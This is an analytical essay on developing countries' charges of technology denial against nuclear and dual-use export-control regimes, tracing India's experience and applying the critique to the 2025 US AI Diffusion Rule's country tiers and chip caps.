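# The Global South critique of technology denial, applied to US controls on AI chips

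## Supplier regimes and the charge of technology denial

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Such laws cover weapons and also dual-use items such as pumps, chemicals, machine tools and computer chips, which have both civilian and military uses. Since the 1970s developing countries have objected to how the main exporting states coordinate these laws. They say the controls keep them from acquiring technology they want for civilian purposes, and critics call the practice technology denial. The dispute began over nuclear technology and has returned over US controls on the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2025 those controls sorted all countries into three tiers of access. Most of the states that make the complaint belong to the Global South, a more political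 than geographical label for the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

### How a supplier regime works

A company that wants to export an item on a control list tells the licensing authority who the buyer is and what the item is for. Officials check whether the buyer might use the item in a weapons programme or pass it on to someone who would (known as diversion). They then approve the sale, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. Many governments also have a "catch-all" rule, which requires a licence for unlisted items when there is reason to suspect a weapons use.

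One country's export controls achieve little while another country sells the same goods. Australia gave an example in its contribution to the United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), which collects the views of 32 governments and the European Union. In August 1984, after UN investigators had confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, Australia put export controls on eight chemicals that Iraq wanted for making those weapons. Fourteen other countries did much the same. Iraq kept obtaining the chemicals because the national lists differed and its buyers could switch between suppliers, often through intermediaries and front companies. In June 1985 the 15 governments met to align their lists, and that meeting became the Australia Group.

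In every supplier regime, an informal group of exporting states agrees on what to control, and each member applies the controls through its own law. Members of the Australia Group made their own licensing decisions from the start. No member could veto another's sale, and membership gave no right to buy controlled goods from other members.

Seven states founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1974, largely in response to India's nuclear test that year, and it had 48 members by 2025. Its lists cover nuclear material, reactors, fuel-cycle equipment and, since 1992, dual-use goods that could help a nuclear weapons programme. Members decide by consensus and tell one another which licences they have refused. The Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987 and with 35 members in 2025, covers missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction and the parts for them. The Wassenaar Arrangement,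 formed in 1996 and with 42 members in 2025, covers conventional arms and many dual-use goods, including electronics and computers, so it is the regime most relevant to AI chips. It succeeded COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and critics of the regimes often cite this history.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

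The legal core of the dispute is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers committed to work towards disarmament, and all parties agreed to share civilian nuclear technology.

Two articles of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are in tension. Article III forbids any party to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs. Article IV gives every party an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy "without discrimination", and commits all of them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. The treaty does not specify how far a supplier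 may restrict exports under Article III before it violates Article IV.

Governments interpret Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty differently, as *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* shows (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann 2025, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute). The United States holds that the article gives no unconditional right to any particular transfer, and that the supplier must first judge whether the transfer fits the treaty's aims. France argued in 2004 that the right covers only non-sensitive items, but accepted that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules for those items might need review to keep them from becoming "unduly stringent". Developing countries read the article's phrase "fullest possible exchange" as a duty on suppliers.

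Meanwhile the NSG tightened its conditions of supply. In 1992, after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, it began requiring buyers of its most sensitive goods to place all their nuclear activities under safeguards. Earlier agreements had often covered only particular plants or shipments. Since 2011 its guidelines have also listed an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, as a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology. A regional inspection system can substitute for the protocol, an exception apparently meant for Argentina and Brazil.

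### The five charges

The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), an organisation of about 120 mostly developing states founded in 1961, has made this critique at treaty meetings for decades. China notes in its submission to the United Nations collection that NAM has protested against undue restrictions on peaceful uses at every summit since Durban in 1998. The movement restated its case in a June 2024 working paper, written during preparations for the treaty's 2026 review conference. The objections of the movement and its individual members fall under five charges: exclusion from rule-making, unequal treatment, restriction of peaceful uses, commercial advantage for suppliers, and unpredictability.

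The Non-Aligned Movement wants "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements" in place of lists that a group of exporters draws up. According to the chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 79 UN member states had adopted nuclear control lists by 2015, many more than the group had members. In effect, the group writes a world standard, and many of the governments that apply it had no vote on its contents.

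Pakistan is the usual example of unequal treatment. It has long complained that NSG members made special arrangements for India and apply their guidelines with a double standard. The complaint is awkward for the suppliers because Pakistan takes their rules as given and asks only that they apply them consistently.

Of the five charges, the one about peaceful uses relies most on legal argument. NAM describes limits on civilian nuclear transfers as "inconsistent" with Article IV and calls for their removal. It accepts the safeguards on all nuclear material that the treaty requires but resists anything beyond them, which explains the long dispute over the additional protocol. Egypt opposes making the protocol a condition for cooperation, and Brazil calls it an unnecessary burden while the nuclear powers fall so far short on disarmament. The technology at stake includes power stations, radioisotopes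 for medical diagnosis and treatment, and radiation for plant breeding and insect control.

Commercial advantage is harder to document from the movement's treaty papers. Developing states have called the NSG a "cartel", which suggests a shared interest in keeping newcomers out of the market, and one of the group's stated purposes is a level playing field among nuclear exporters. That purpose can also be read innocently, because a supplier that insists on safeguards will lose sales to a rival that does not. There is better evidence of a competitive motive outside the nuclear field. Maletta and colleagues note that US officials have described export controls, together with subsidies, as a way to stay ahead of other states in key technologies.

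On unpredictability, the 2024 working paper objects to "certain unilateral, politically motivated restrictions", mainly meaning sanctions. A hospital or utility planning twenty years ahead cannot easily rely on a supply that depends on relations between two governments. The conditions added in 1992 and 2011 raise the same concern, because buyers that had met the old conditions then faced new ones.

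### The suppliers' reply

Supplier governments answer first that the controls carry out duties under international law. No state can honour Article III without some means of stopping an unsafeguarded sale. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, goes further by obliging every state to control goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Suppliers can also point out that the treaty's own members recommended safeguards on all nuclear activities as a condition of supply at their 1990 review conference, two years before the NSG adopted the rule. The additional protocol has a weaker basis in the 1968 text, since the IAEA approved the model for it only in 1997. Its defenders point out that ordinary safeguards missed secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea, and that in a country without the protocol the IAEA cannot confirm that all nuclear material is in peaceful use.

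They also say that refusals are rare. The NSG stated in 2022 that its members had turned down few treaty parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. EU member states issued 813 refusals across all types of dual-use goods in 2022, and the refused exports were worth 0.04 per cent of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world.

These figures are weaker evidence than the suppliers suggest. The NSG neither collects nor publishes data on licences, so its statement cannot be checked. The European percentage compares refused dual-use sales with all exports, including ordinary goods such as cars and cheese, so it would look small under almost any licensing policy. Neither figure counts buyers who did not apply because a refusal seemed certain. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation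 on Peaceful Uses”* (2024) disputes a similar claim, that controls affect under one per cent of world trade and that authorities refuse only a single-digit share of applications. It replies that this one per cent contains the most advanced equipment and that the refused applications come mostly from developing countries, but it gives no figures to support this. Both sides are arguing about refusal rates by destination and type of good, which hardly any government publishes.

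Suppliers argue that common rules make trade possible. An official who knows what other governments know about a buyer can approve a sale that would otherwise look too risky. Australia warned that if wider disclosure made members less willing to share intelligence, licensing authorities would become more cautious and refuse more sales. Small states also benefit, because the regimes publish their control lists for free and few governments could track every development in nuclear engineering or chemistry on their own. Some trade data are consistent with the argument, since countries that adopt export controls tend to import and export more high technology. But the causation could run the other way, because a country whose high-technology trade is growing has more reason to adopt controls.

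Australia also maintained that there is no evidence that a government's cooperation in the regimes has ever caused an export for peaceful purposes to fail. This claim is narrower than it looks, because the regimes do not issue licenses and every refusal is therefore a national decision. Maletta and colleagues make the same distinction when they suggest that much of the criticism should be directed at individual states rather than the NSG. They are right about responsibility, but the distinction does little to help an importer whose application failed after regime members shared a warning.

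The SIPRI study gives critics the least support on the charge that the controls held back civilian nuclear power. Research on why some countries complete nuclear power programmes and others give up has tended to point to domestic politics, economics and the shock of accidents abroad, and has not singled out export controls. The study also finds it difficult to isolate the effect of controls from everything else that shapes the nuclear trade, and calls for detailed case studies. The EU, whose members all belong to the NSG, funded the study, which nonetheless urges the group to be more open about its work and to take questions and feedback from states outside it.

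### The General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses

In 2021 China took the dispute from the nuclear meetings to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote. Its resolution, which has the same title as the UN collection of governments' views, came before the Assembly again in 2022, 2024 and 2026. Assembly resolutions of this kind carry political weight but are not binding.

The resolution borrows heavily from Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It recognises an inalienable right of all states to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons contain similar promises. The resolution drops the treaty's limit to nuclear energy and refers to technology in general. This matters a good deal for computer chips, since no arms control treaty promises anyone access to them.

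The 2021 and 2022 versions of the resolution noted with concern that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persisted. The United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), the version adopted that year, calls the restrictions "undue and increasing". The Assembly also condemned "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" and the attempt to impose them through the control arrangements, and it urged states not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations. The text does not define its key word, "undue", or name a body that could identify an undue restriction, which helps to explain why so many governments with different grievances support it. Cuba and Iran, for instance, used the debates to protest against sanctions.

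Support for the resolution has grown with each vote. United Nations records show 78 votes in favour in 2021, 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024. Votes against stayed at 53, while abstentions fell from 32 to 28 and then 24. Because abstentions fell by only eight between 2021 and 2024, while 19 more states took part, the gain did not come mainly from persuaded abstainers. China had worked for those votes. At a summit in Beijing in September 2024, it signed a declaration with 53 African countries that included a promise to support the resolution.

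The opponents in 2024 were the United States, Canada, nearly all of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Israel, Türkiye and a few others, including Argentina, which had abstained two years earlier. Most of Africa and Asia voted in favour. So did six members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (China, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Brazil), which makes it hard to describe the vote as outsiders against suppliers. Mexico, also a member, abstained, as did Chile and the Philippines.

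India and Brazil, two of the largest developing countries, have been more guarded. India has abstained on the resolution every time. Brazil, an NSG member that had recently chaired the group, abstained in 2022 and voted in favour in 2024. In 2024 the First Committee, where all member states debate disarmament before the Assembly decides, also voted separately on two paragraphs, and the United Nations report on that committee's vote (2024) lists how each country voted. India voted against the paragraph on "undue and increasing restrictions" and against another that encouraged further dialogue and possible guiding principles, then abstained on the whole resolution. Brazil abstained on the restrictions paragraph, supported the one on dialogue and then voted for the resolution.

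Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also declined to endorse the sentence about restrictions but voted for the text as a whole. The committee kept that sentence by 87 votes to 53, compared with 102 to 53 for the full draft, though part of the difference comes from states that sat out the vote on the paragraph. A vote for the resolution is therefore reliable evidence that a government wants more access and more say, but weaker evidence that it accepts China's account of who is at fault.

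The First Committee adopted the fourth text on 31 October 2026, Beijing time, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (*外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持*, 2026). The full Assembly followed on 4 December, according to the state news agency Xinhua (万 and 曹, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the resolution passed with a high vote but gave no numbers. He tied it to the rapid development of AI and a widening gap between North and South, and accused unnamed states of abusing export controls to build a "technological iron curtain".

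The main objection to the resolutions, made by several governments and commentators, is that they are a Chinese campaign against US semiconductor controls, conducted in the name of the developing world. China's 2022 submission to the United Nations lends this some support. It listed AI and semiconductors among the fields in which "certain States" block normal transfers, and in it China complained at length of the harm to itself. China, which sponsored the resolutions, also belongs to the NSG, runs a national control system as membership requires, and said in the same submission that it draws on the regimes' lists. Opponents add that the real danger to the export control system is China's policy of military-civil fusion, which moves technology from civilian firms to the armed forces and so makes any assurance of peaceful use hard to trust.

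China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs answers that there is no contradiction. It accepts that states may control dual-use goods to protect their security, says that necessary controls serve both non-proliferation and development, and presents the resolution as faithful to the regimes' declared purpose of not interfering with civilian trade. It says it opposes turning the regimes into a new COCOM. It also cites the NAM summit of January 2024 and a 2023 summit of developing countries in Havana as proof that other countries share its demand.

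The answer works fairly well against the accusation of hypocrisy over membership, since a state can belong to a group and object to how others use it. It is less convincing against the accusation of self-interest, and because "undue" is not defined, China can count its own controls as necessary and American ones as excessive. China's proposals have become more modest. In 2022 it asked states to consider a universal framework, negotiated in the General Assembly, and suggested a UN expert or working group on peaceful uses. By 2024 it had dropped both ideas and asked that developing countries be guaranteed a part in making the rules. The resolution's demands were also reduced, from regimes "open to participation by all states" in the 2022 version to regimes that are "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" in its successor.

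## India: from target of controls to member of three regimes

India spent four decades as a target of supplier controls and then joined most of the groups that write them. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian research reactor that used American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which histories date to either 1974 or 1975 because its first meetings, in London, came the year after the test. India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

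### Fuel for Tarapur

The first big refusal concerned fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, which had run since 1969 on enriched uranium that India could not make. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply the fuel for thirty years. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required buyers to put all their nuclear activities under international inspection. India accepted inspectors at Tarapur but not at its other sites. President Carter got one more shipment past Congress in 1980, and in 1982 the United States agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

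France, and later China and Russia, supplied fuel to keep the reactors running. Indian engineers developed a fuel that mixed uranium with plutonium, but it met only a small part of the need, so India never replaced the American fuel with its own.

Tarapur is a strong example of the unpredictability critics complain of, because a new law overrode the terms of an existing contract. But the United States had a grievance too. Gary Milhollin, a law professor who campaigned against nuclear exports, wrote in The Washington Post in 1990 that India had promised to use the plutonium from Tarapur's spent fuel only for peaceful purposes and was now threatening to declare it free for use in weapons. He estimated that there was enough for about 320 bombs.

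### The Cray supercomputers

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, published in December 1986. Less powerful computers needed more than 150 hours, over half the forecast period. US officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use it to design nuclear weapons. They first wanted Americans to operate the machine and make surprise inspections, but India rejected these terms as an infringement of its sovereignty.

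India could hardly buy one anywhere else, because the United States and Japan were the only suppliers and had agreed in 1984 on common limits for exports to other countries.

The two governments settled in 1987. President Reagan told Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi, in a letter now in the National Security Archive (1987), that the safeguards agreed in New Delhi were a satisfactory basis for a sale. But India had asked for the two-processor Cray XMP-24, which Washington considered too sophisticated to release. In October India accepted the single-processor XMP-14 for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. No other developing country had been cleared to buy one.

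Indian accounts often simplify this to a refusal. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, a presentation by the state computing centre that India founded in response, lists the sale as "denied". The government of the day played down the difference between the machines. A minister told the upper house of parliament that the smaller one "meets India's needs" and used identical processors, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1987). Gandhi had been less satisfied a month earlier, when he told Reagan in a letter, also in the National Security Archive, that he hoped the model would be "upgraded quickly to fully meet our requirements".

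*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) recounts that the XMP-14 went into service at the national weather forecasting centre in March 1989 and stayed under direct US security until 1994. In 1992 the Indian press complained that aeronautical engineers working on a combat aircraft and missiles had been turned away from the machine. Cray used the same story as evidence that the safeguards worked.

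A second sale failed altogether. Around 1990 Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, and US agencies then argued for two years over how to prevent its use for weapons. India withdrew from the purchase in December 1992. By then nobody else wanted the computer, and Cray was using its parts for testing. This account comes from a Washington Post report of March 1993, reprinted in Cray History's *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*.

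Milhollin's article had argued for refusing this sale. US regulations listed five criteria for buyers, including NPT membership and inspection of all nuclear sites, and India met none of them. Inspectors would also have struggled to detect misuse, because the calculations for airflow around an aircraft and a missile are much the same. The institute was studying stresses on rocket bodies, and the intermediate-range missile that India first launched in 1989 had a first stage from its civilian space programme. The shared first stage counts against the claim that the controls obstructed purely peaceful work.

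### PARAM

India decided in 1987 to build its own supercomputer and set up C-DAC, the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, in August 1988. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* gives the best technical account. C-DAC linked up to 256 cheap processors and split each problem among them, an approach called parallel processing, whereas Cray relied on a few very fast custom processors. C-DAC showed a 64-processor prototype in Europe in 1990 and delivered the full machine, called PARAM, in August 1991, on time and within its budget of 375 million rupees. Patnaik converts this to about $12 million, which fits the mid-1990s exchange rate. At the 1988 rate it was nearer $27 million, more than the XMP-14 cost.

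The Post reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had failed to get. Patnaik gives more modest figures for the first full machine, which had a theoretical peak of 1,000 megaflops (millions of calculations per second) but reached only 100 to 200 in real applications. One processor of the Cray XMP series peaked at roughly 200, so the two were roughly comparable for practical work, though PARAM users had to rewrite their programs to reach that speed.

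A trial of PARAM on the weather centre's own forecasting code ended in dispute. An engineer who had worked on it said the machine's results were inexact and its performance unstable, while C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, insisted it had met the benchmarks. Neither was neutral, since Bhatkar ran C-DAC and the engineer had since moved to Cray's parent company.

But a PARAM cost only about $350,000, and by 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 of them, four abroad. A Cray official complained that the US government had "essentially created competition" for its own industry. In the same report, Milhollin took the opposite view, arguing that the policy had worked if India had to make do with a weaker machine of its own.

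PARAM also depended on a gap in the controls. The United States restricted finished supercomputers, but the processors used in PARAM remained on sale. C-DAC imported them, at first from the British firm Inmos and from 1992 from the American firm Intel. Today's controls cover the AI chips themselves, so a country that cannot buy them cannot build a substitute in the same way.

Washington loosened the rules soon afterwards, mainly because ordinary computers were catching up. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) describes how officials raised the threshold for a supercomputer about tenfold in 1993, after office workstations had begun to reach the old one. In 1996 an American company shipped a supercomputer to the same Bangalore institute that had lost its Cray, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998).

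### The cryogenic rocket engine

The space programme waited much longer for its substitute. In 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation ordered cryogenic engines, and the technology to make them, from the Russian agency Glavkosmos. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and India needed them to lift heavy communications satellites. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on both organisations, saying the deal breached the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines.

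The American objection matched the regime's rules, but neither Russia nor India was a member at the time. The regime's strictest category includes the engines and stages of large space launchers, and *An Evaluation of Multilateral Export Control Regimes Against Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Das, 2021) notes that members should normally refuse such exports whatever their purpose. Indian critics added that a cryogenic engine makes a poor weapon, because crews must load its super-cold fuel shortly before launch. They also suspected a commercial motive, since an American company had offered India similar engines at a higher price.

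Russia gave way in 1993 and sold India seven finished stages without the technology to make them. India started its own engine project in 1994. The first flight failed in April 2010, and the second succeeded in January 2014, almost 22 years after the sanctions. The Indian engine was close to the Russian one in design and thrust, so India had spent two decades developing an engine similar to the one it had tried to buy in 1991. Some of the delay had domestic causes, including the 1994 arrest of the project's head scientist on spying charges that the courts later found baseless.

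### Did denial make India self-reliant?

Indian politicians and scientists often say that the refusals helped the country. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami's February 2026 paper for the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, makes a more careful version of this argument. It says denial works when the suppliers control the supply chain and act together, and when the target has neither strong research of its own nor other partners. Its examples of successful denial are Iraq in the 1980s and North Korea, which tried to obtain chip-making technology. It says denial tends to backfire against a country with capable scientists, especially if that country can find help elsewhere.

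India's nuclear programme had the scientists but few foreign partners. It eventually mastered the whole fuel cycle, from making heavy water to building reactors, but Goswami concedes "huge costs and delays" that foreign help would have reduced. The space programme had both scientists and foreign partners, and now sells cheap satellite launches around the world.

The framework helps sort cases but does not prove that denial caused the successes. Goswami classifies each case after its outcome is known and does not estimate what India would have built with free access to imports. The supercomputer case also fits less well than the paper suggests. Goswami links those controls to India's 1998 nuclear tests, although they began more than ten years earlier, and describes them as mostly unilateral, although the only other supplier had agreed to similar limits.

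Some evidence suggests that Indian computing would have developed anyway. The National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore found its existing machine too slow and had a small parallel computer running in 1986, before the refusal of the XMP-24. Patnaik attributes the founding of C-DAC both to the delays over the Cray and to a belief that India had the talent to do the work. The refusal probably brought money and urgency to a field that already existed.

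Self-reliance did not last either. The NCMRWF, the weather centre for which India had wanted the Cray, ran some forecasts on Indian machines, but it lists new Cray or IBM computers in 2001, 2006, 2010, 2013 and 2017, and its next one was French. India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own parallel computer, was planning to buy a Cray by 1996. Bhatkar objected to letting Cray back into the market at all, which suggests that the embargo had been protecting C-DAC from competition. Goswami reports that a national programme begun in 2015 has installed 37 supercomputers with about half their content made in India. The best known of them, AIRAWAT, runs on chips from the American company Nvidia.

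The nuclear record is similar. A 1982 CIA report, *India's Nuclear Procurement Strategy*, described a "growing crisis" in the civilian programme and Indian attempts to get round the controls through grey-market purchases. Twenty years after the test, India's reactors had a total capacity of 2,035 megawatts, according to Milhollin's organisation, the Wisconsin Project. Two large modern reactors can produce as much. By 2008 many Indian plants were running at about half capacity for lack of uranium.

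India gained real industries from these years, above all in rockets and heavy-water reactors, and a generation of engineers who could build parallel computers. But it faced delays of three to twenty years and needed a good deal of foreign help. A smaller country with fewer scientists would probably have faced the delays without developing such industries.

### From outsider to applicant

In the 1990s India was still one of the main countries making this critique. It sponsored General Assembly resolutions that called for universal, non-discriminatory guidelines on dual-use exports, negotiated among all interested states. Its approach changed after July 2005, when the United States offered civilian nuclear cooperation. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors, and it repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons again.

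On 6 September 2008 the NSG exempted India from the rule that a buyer must have all its nuclear activities under safeguards. India could now import reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons. Das compares this position with that of the five nuclear powers recognised in the NPT. Goswami reads the US agreement as an admission that denial had failed. Supporters of the agreement could answer that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection than thirty years of denial had.

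India then joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. It had already begun to act as a supplier. In April 1995, according to a timeline in the NCBS Archives, India put parallel supercomputers on its own list of goods that need an export licence. American critics had worried that India would sell its PARAM machines to Iran, Iraq or Libya, and the Indian government evidently saw the value of export controls once it had technology of its own to restrict.

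India remains outside the NSG. It applied in May 2016, but when the members met in Seoul that June, China insisted that a new member must have signed the NPT. Because the group works by consensus, China's objection was enough to block India. Several other governments also wanted agreed criteria before admitting anyone outside the treaty. Das finds that India meets the group's other listed criteria, and the United States has argued that treaty membership should not be mandatory. China thus helped to keep a large developing country out of a supplier regime, and it later sponsored the UN resolutions on peaceful uses.

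India's choice weakens the critique as a case against supplier regimes in principle. After calling these regimes discriminatory for decades, India asked to join four of them, adopted their control lists and now enforces those lists on others. This also helps to explain its abstentions on China's resolutions. The charge of exclusion from rule-making looks different too, since membership satisfied much of India's complaint without any change to the regimes themselves.

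The Indian settlement, however, strengthened the charge of unequal treatment. The NSG made an exception for a country with a large market, an established nuclear industry and growing strategic value to Washington as a counterweight to China. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and has not signed the NPT, applied to join the group in the same month as India and has no such waiver. Pakistan also had a weaker case because the network of its scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Most developing countries have no such record of proliferation, but they also lack India's bargaining power, and the settlement gave them no say in the rules.

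## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The rule sorted all countries into three groups and put India in the middle one. India had joined three supplier regimes by 2018, but the United States still did not count it among its most trusted buyers of AI chips.

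The United States had required licences for advanced AI chips going to China since October 2022, and a year later it extended the requirement to other countries, including the Gulf states. Chinese companies got round the controls by buying through subsidiaries in places where no licence was required. Licensing case by case was also slow. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes how the Emirati company G42 obtained Nvidia chips only after months of talks. G42 had to give up its investments in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as a partner. Officials wanted standard terms to replace such deals.

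### Three tiers

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. The widest exception was for 18 allies, which commentators called Tier 1: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve countries of western and northern Europe. Companies based there could buy without limit if they certified that they would not pass the chips on. BIS chose these countries by two tests. The first was whether the government had measures against diversion. The second, which is more about political alignment than smuggling, was whether local firms were likely to use AI in ways that served the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

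Tier 3 consisted of countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also very poor countries such as Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan. The rule kept the existing near-ban on sales to all Tier 3 countries.

Tier 2 consisted of all other countries, about 150 according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). A buyer there could obtain up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US rules, each year without a licence. Larger orders needed a licence, which BIS would presume to approve until the country as a whole reached its cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse. A government could double its country's cap by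 giving Washington assurances about how it would protect the chips.

Companies with an authorisation could go well beyond the national cap. A data centre company from any country outside Tier 3 could apply for one if it met US security standards and did not depend on Chinese suppliers. By 2027, an authorised company could have up to 5,064 million TPP in one country. BIS chose that limit to keep such clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind those needed for the most advanced models.

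Tier 1 companies such as Microsoft and Google could get a single authorisation for data centres around the world. They could put no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power in countries outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with a million chips could place up to 70,000 in India and up to 250,000 in Tier 2 as a whole. Chips that went to authorised companies did not count against the national cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

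### The cap in chips

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At that rate, 790,000,000 TPP equals about 49,924 H100s, which the White House rounded to 50,000 in its summary of the rule.

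Nvidia's next chip, the B200, performs about 2,250 trillion such operations a second, or 36,000 TPP, so the same cap allows only 21,944 of them. The table shows the same calculation for the GB300, which came after the B200, and for the rule's other limits.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Small orders, per buyer per year | National cap, 2025–2027 | One authorised company in one country, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
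| H100 | 15,824 | 1,700 | 49,900 | 320,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 750 | 21,900 | 140,700 |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | 450 | 13,200 | 84,400 |

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reaches nearly the same numbers and concludes that the caps would shrink in practice. The number of chips would have fallen, but 13,200 GB300s have about the same rated computing power as 50,000 H100s. A Tier 2 country would have kept its computing power but fallen behind others, because AI developers elsewhere build larger clusters every year. Although CSIS estimates that it represented at least twice the computing power used to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, the cap would have looked modest by 2027.

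### Reactions in India and elsewhere

Indian officials responded mildly, and none of those quoted here spoke of technology denial. The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export Sources* (2025) quotes unnamed officials who told the news agency PTI three days after the announcement, "We are evaluating the impact." Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India’s AI Mission?* quotes another official, who said the rule was "not an immediate crisis" and that India would raise it through its existing technology partnership with Washington.

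The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) mentions that several US partners, including India and Israel, complained about being left out of the top group. A country that makes this complaint accepts that the United States may rank countries and is asking for a higher place.

Indian industry worried mainly about delay. The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association expected little effect in the short term but feared that uncertainty over licences would hold back larger projects. In *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025) summarised an April 2025 meeting of officials, companies and experts from both countries. They reported that the predominant view in India was that the rule would constrain American investment in data centres there. An executive from a US chip company expected India to soon reach its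 cap of roughly 17,000 of the newer chips. Chaudhuri and Mohanty nevertheless called the rule's rationale sound. They recommended caps that reflected a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States.

American companies were much angrier. Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", and Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both stood to lose sales or investments.

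Analysts disagreed about how much India would lose. *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced chips*, from the Takshashila Institution, which later published Goswami's study of technology denial, noted that the government's AI programme planned to install only 10,000 to 18,000. The institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* said that India "could have gotten all the chips it wanted" for the next few years. But CSIS ranked India as the second hardest-hit country, after Malaysia, because of private plans such as Reliance Industries' proposed three-gigawatt data centre campus in Gujarat. If each H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that campus could power two million of them. The rule left ample room for the government's programme but not for a project of that size, even with a company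 authorisation.

Indian analysts came closer than officials to the older critique. Raj Shekhar, who works for the Indian software industry association Nasscom, wrote for the think tank ORF America that the rule restricted "almost the entire Majority World", another name for the Global South. But he found the earlier controls on China "understandable", and suggested that Washington offer chips in return for cooperation on AI safety, data and tariffs. Takshashila was more concerned about dependence, because a company that built its data centres to American requirements would find it costly to switch to another country's hardware later.

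### The five charges applied to the rule

The critics have a strong case on exclusion from rule-making. BIS had already set the tiers when it invited public comments, which were open until May, and no foreign government had a vote on them. The White House did say that officials had consulted foreign allies and partners, among others, over ten months. India had dealt with its exclusion from the supplier regimes by joining them, but the Diffusion Rule created no group that it could join. A government could sign an agreement for a higher cap, but the rule did not mention moving up to Tier 1, which the Carnegie Endowment pointed out when it proposed a clearer path.

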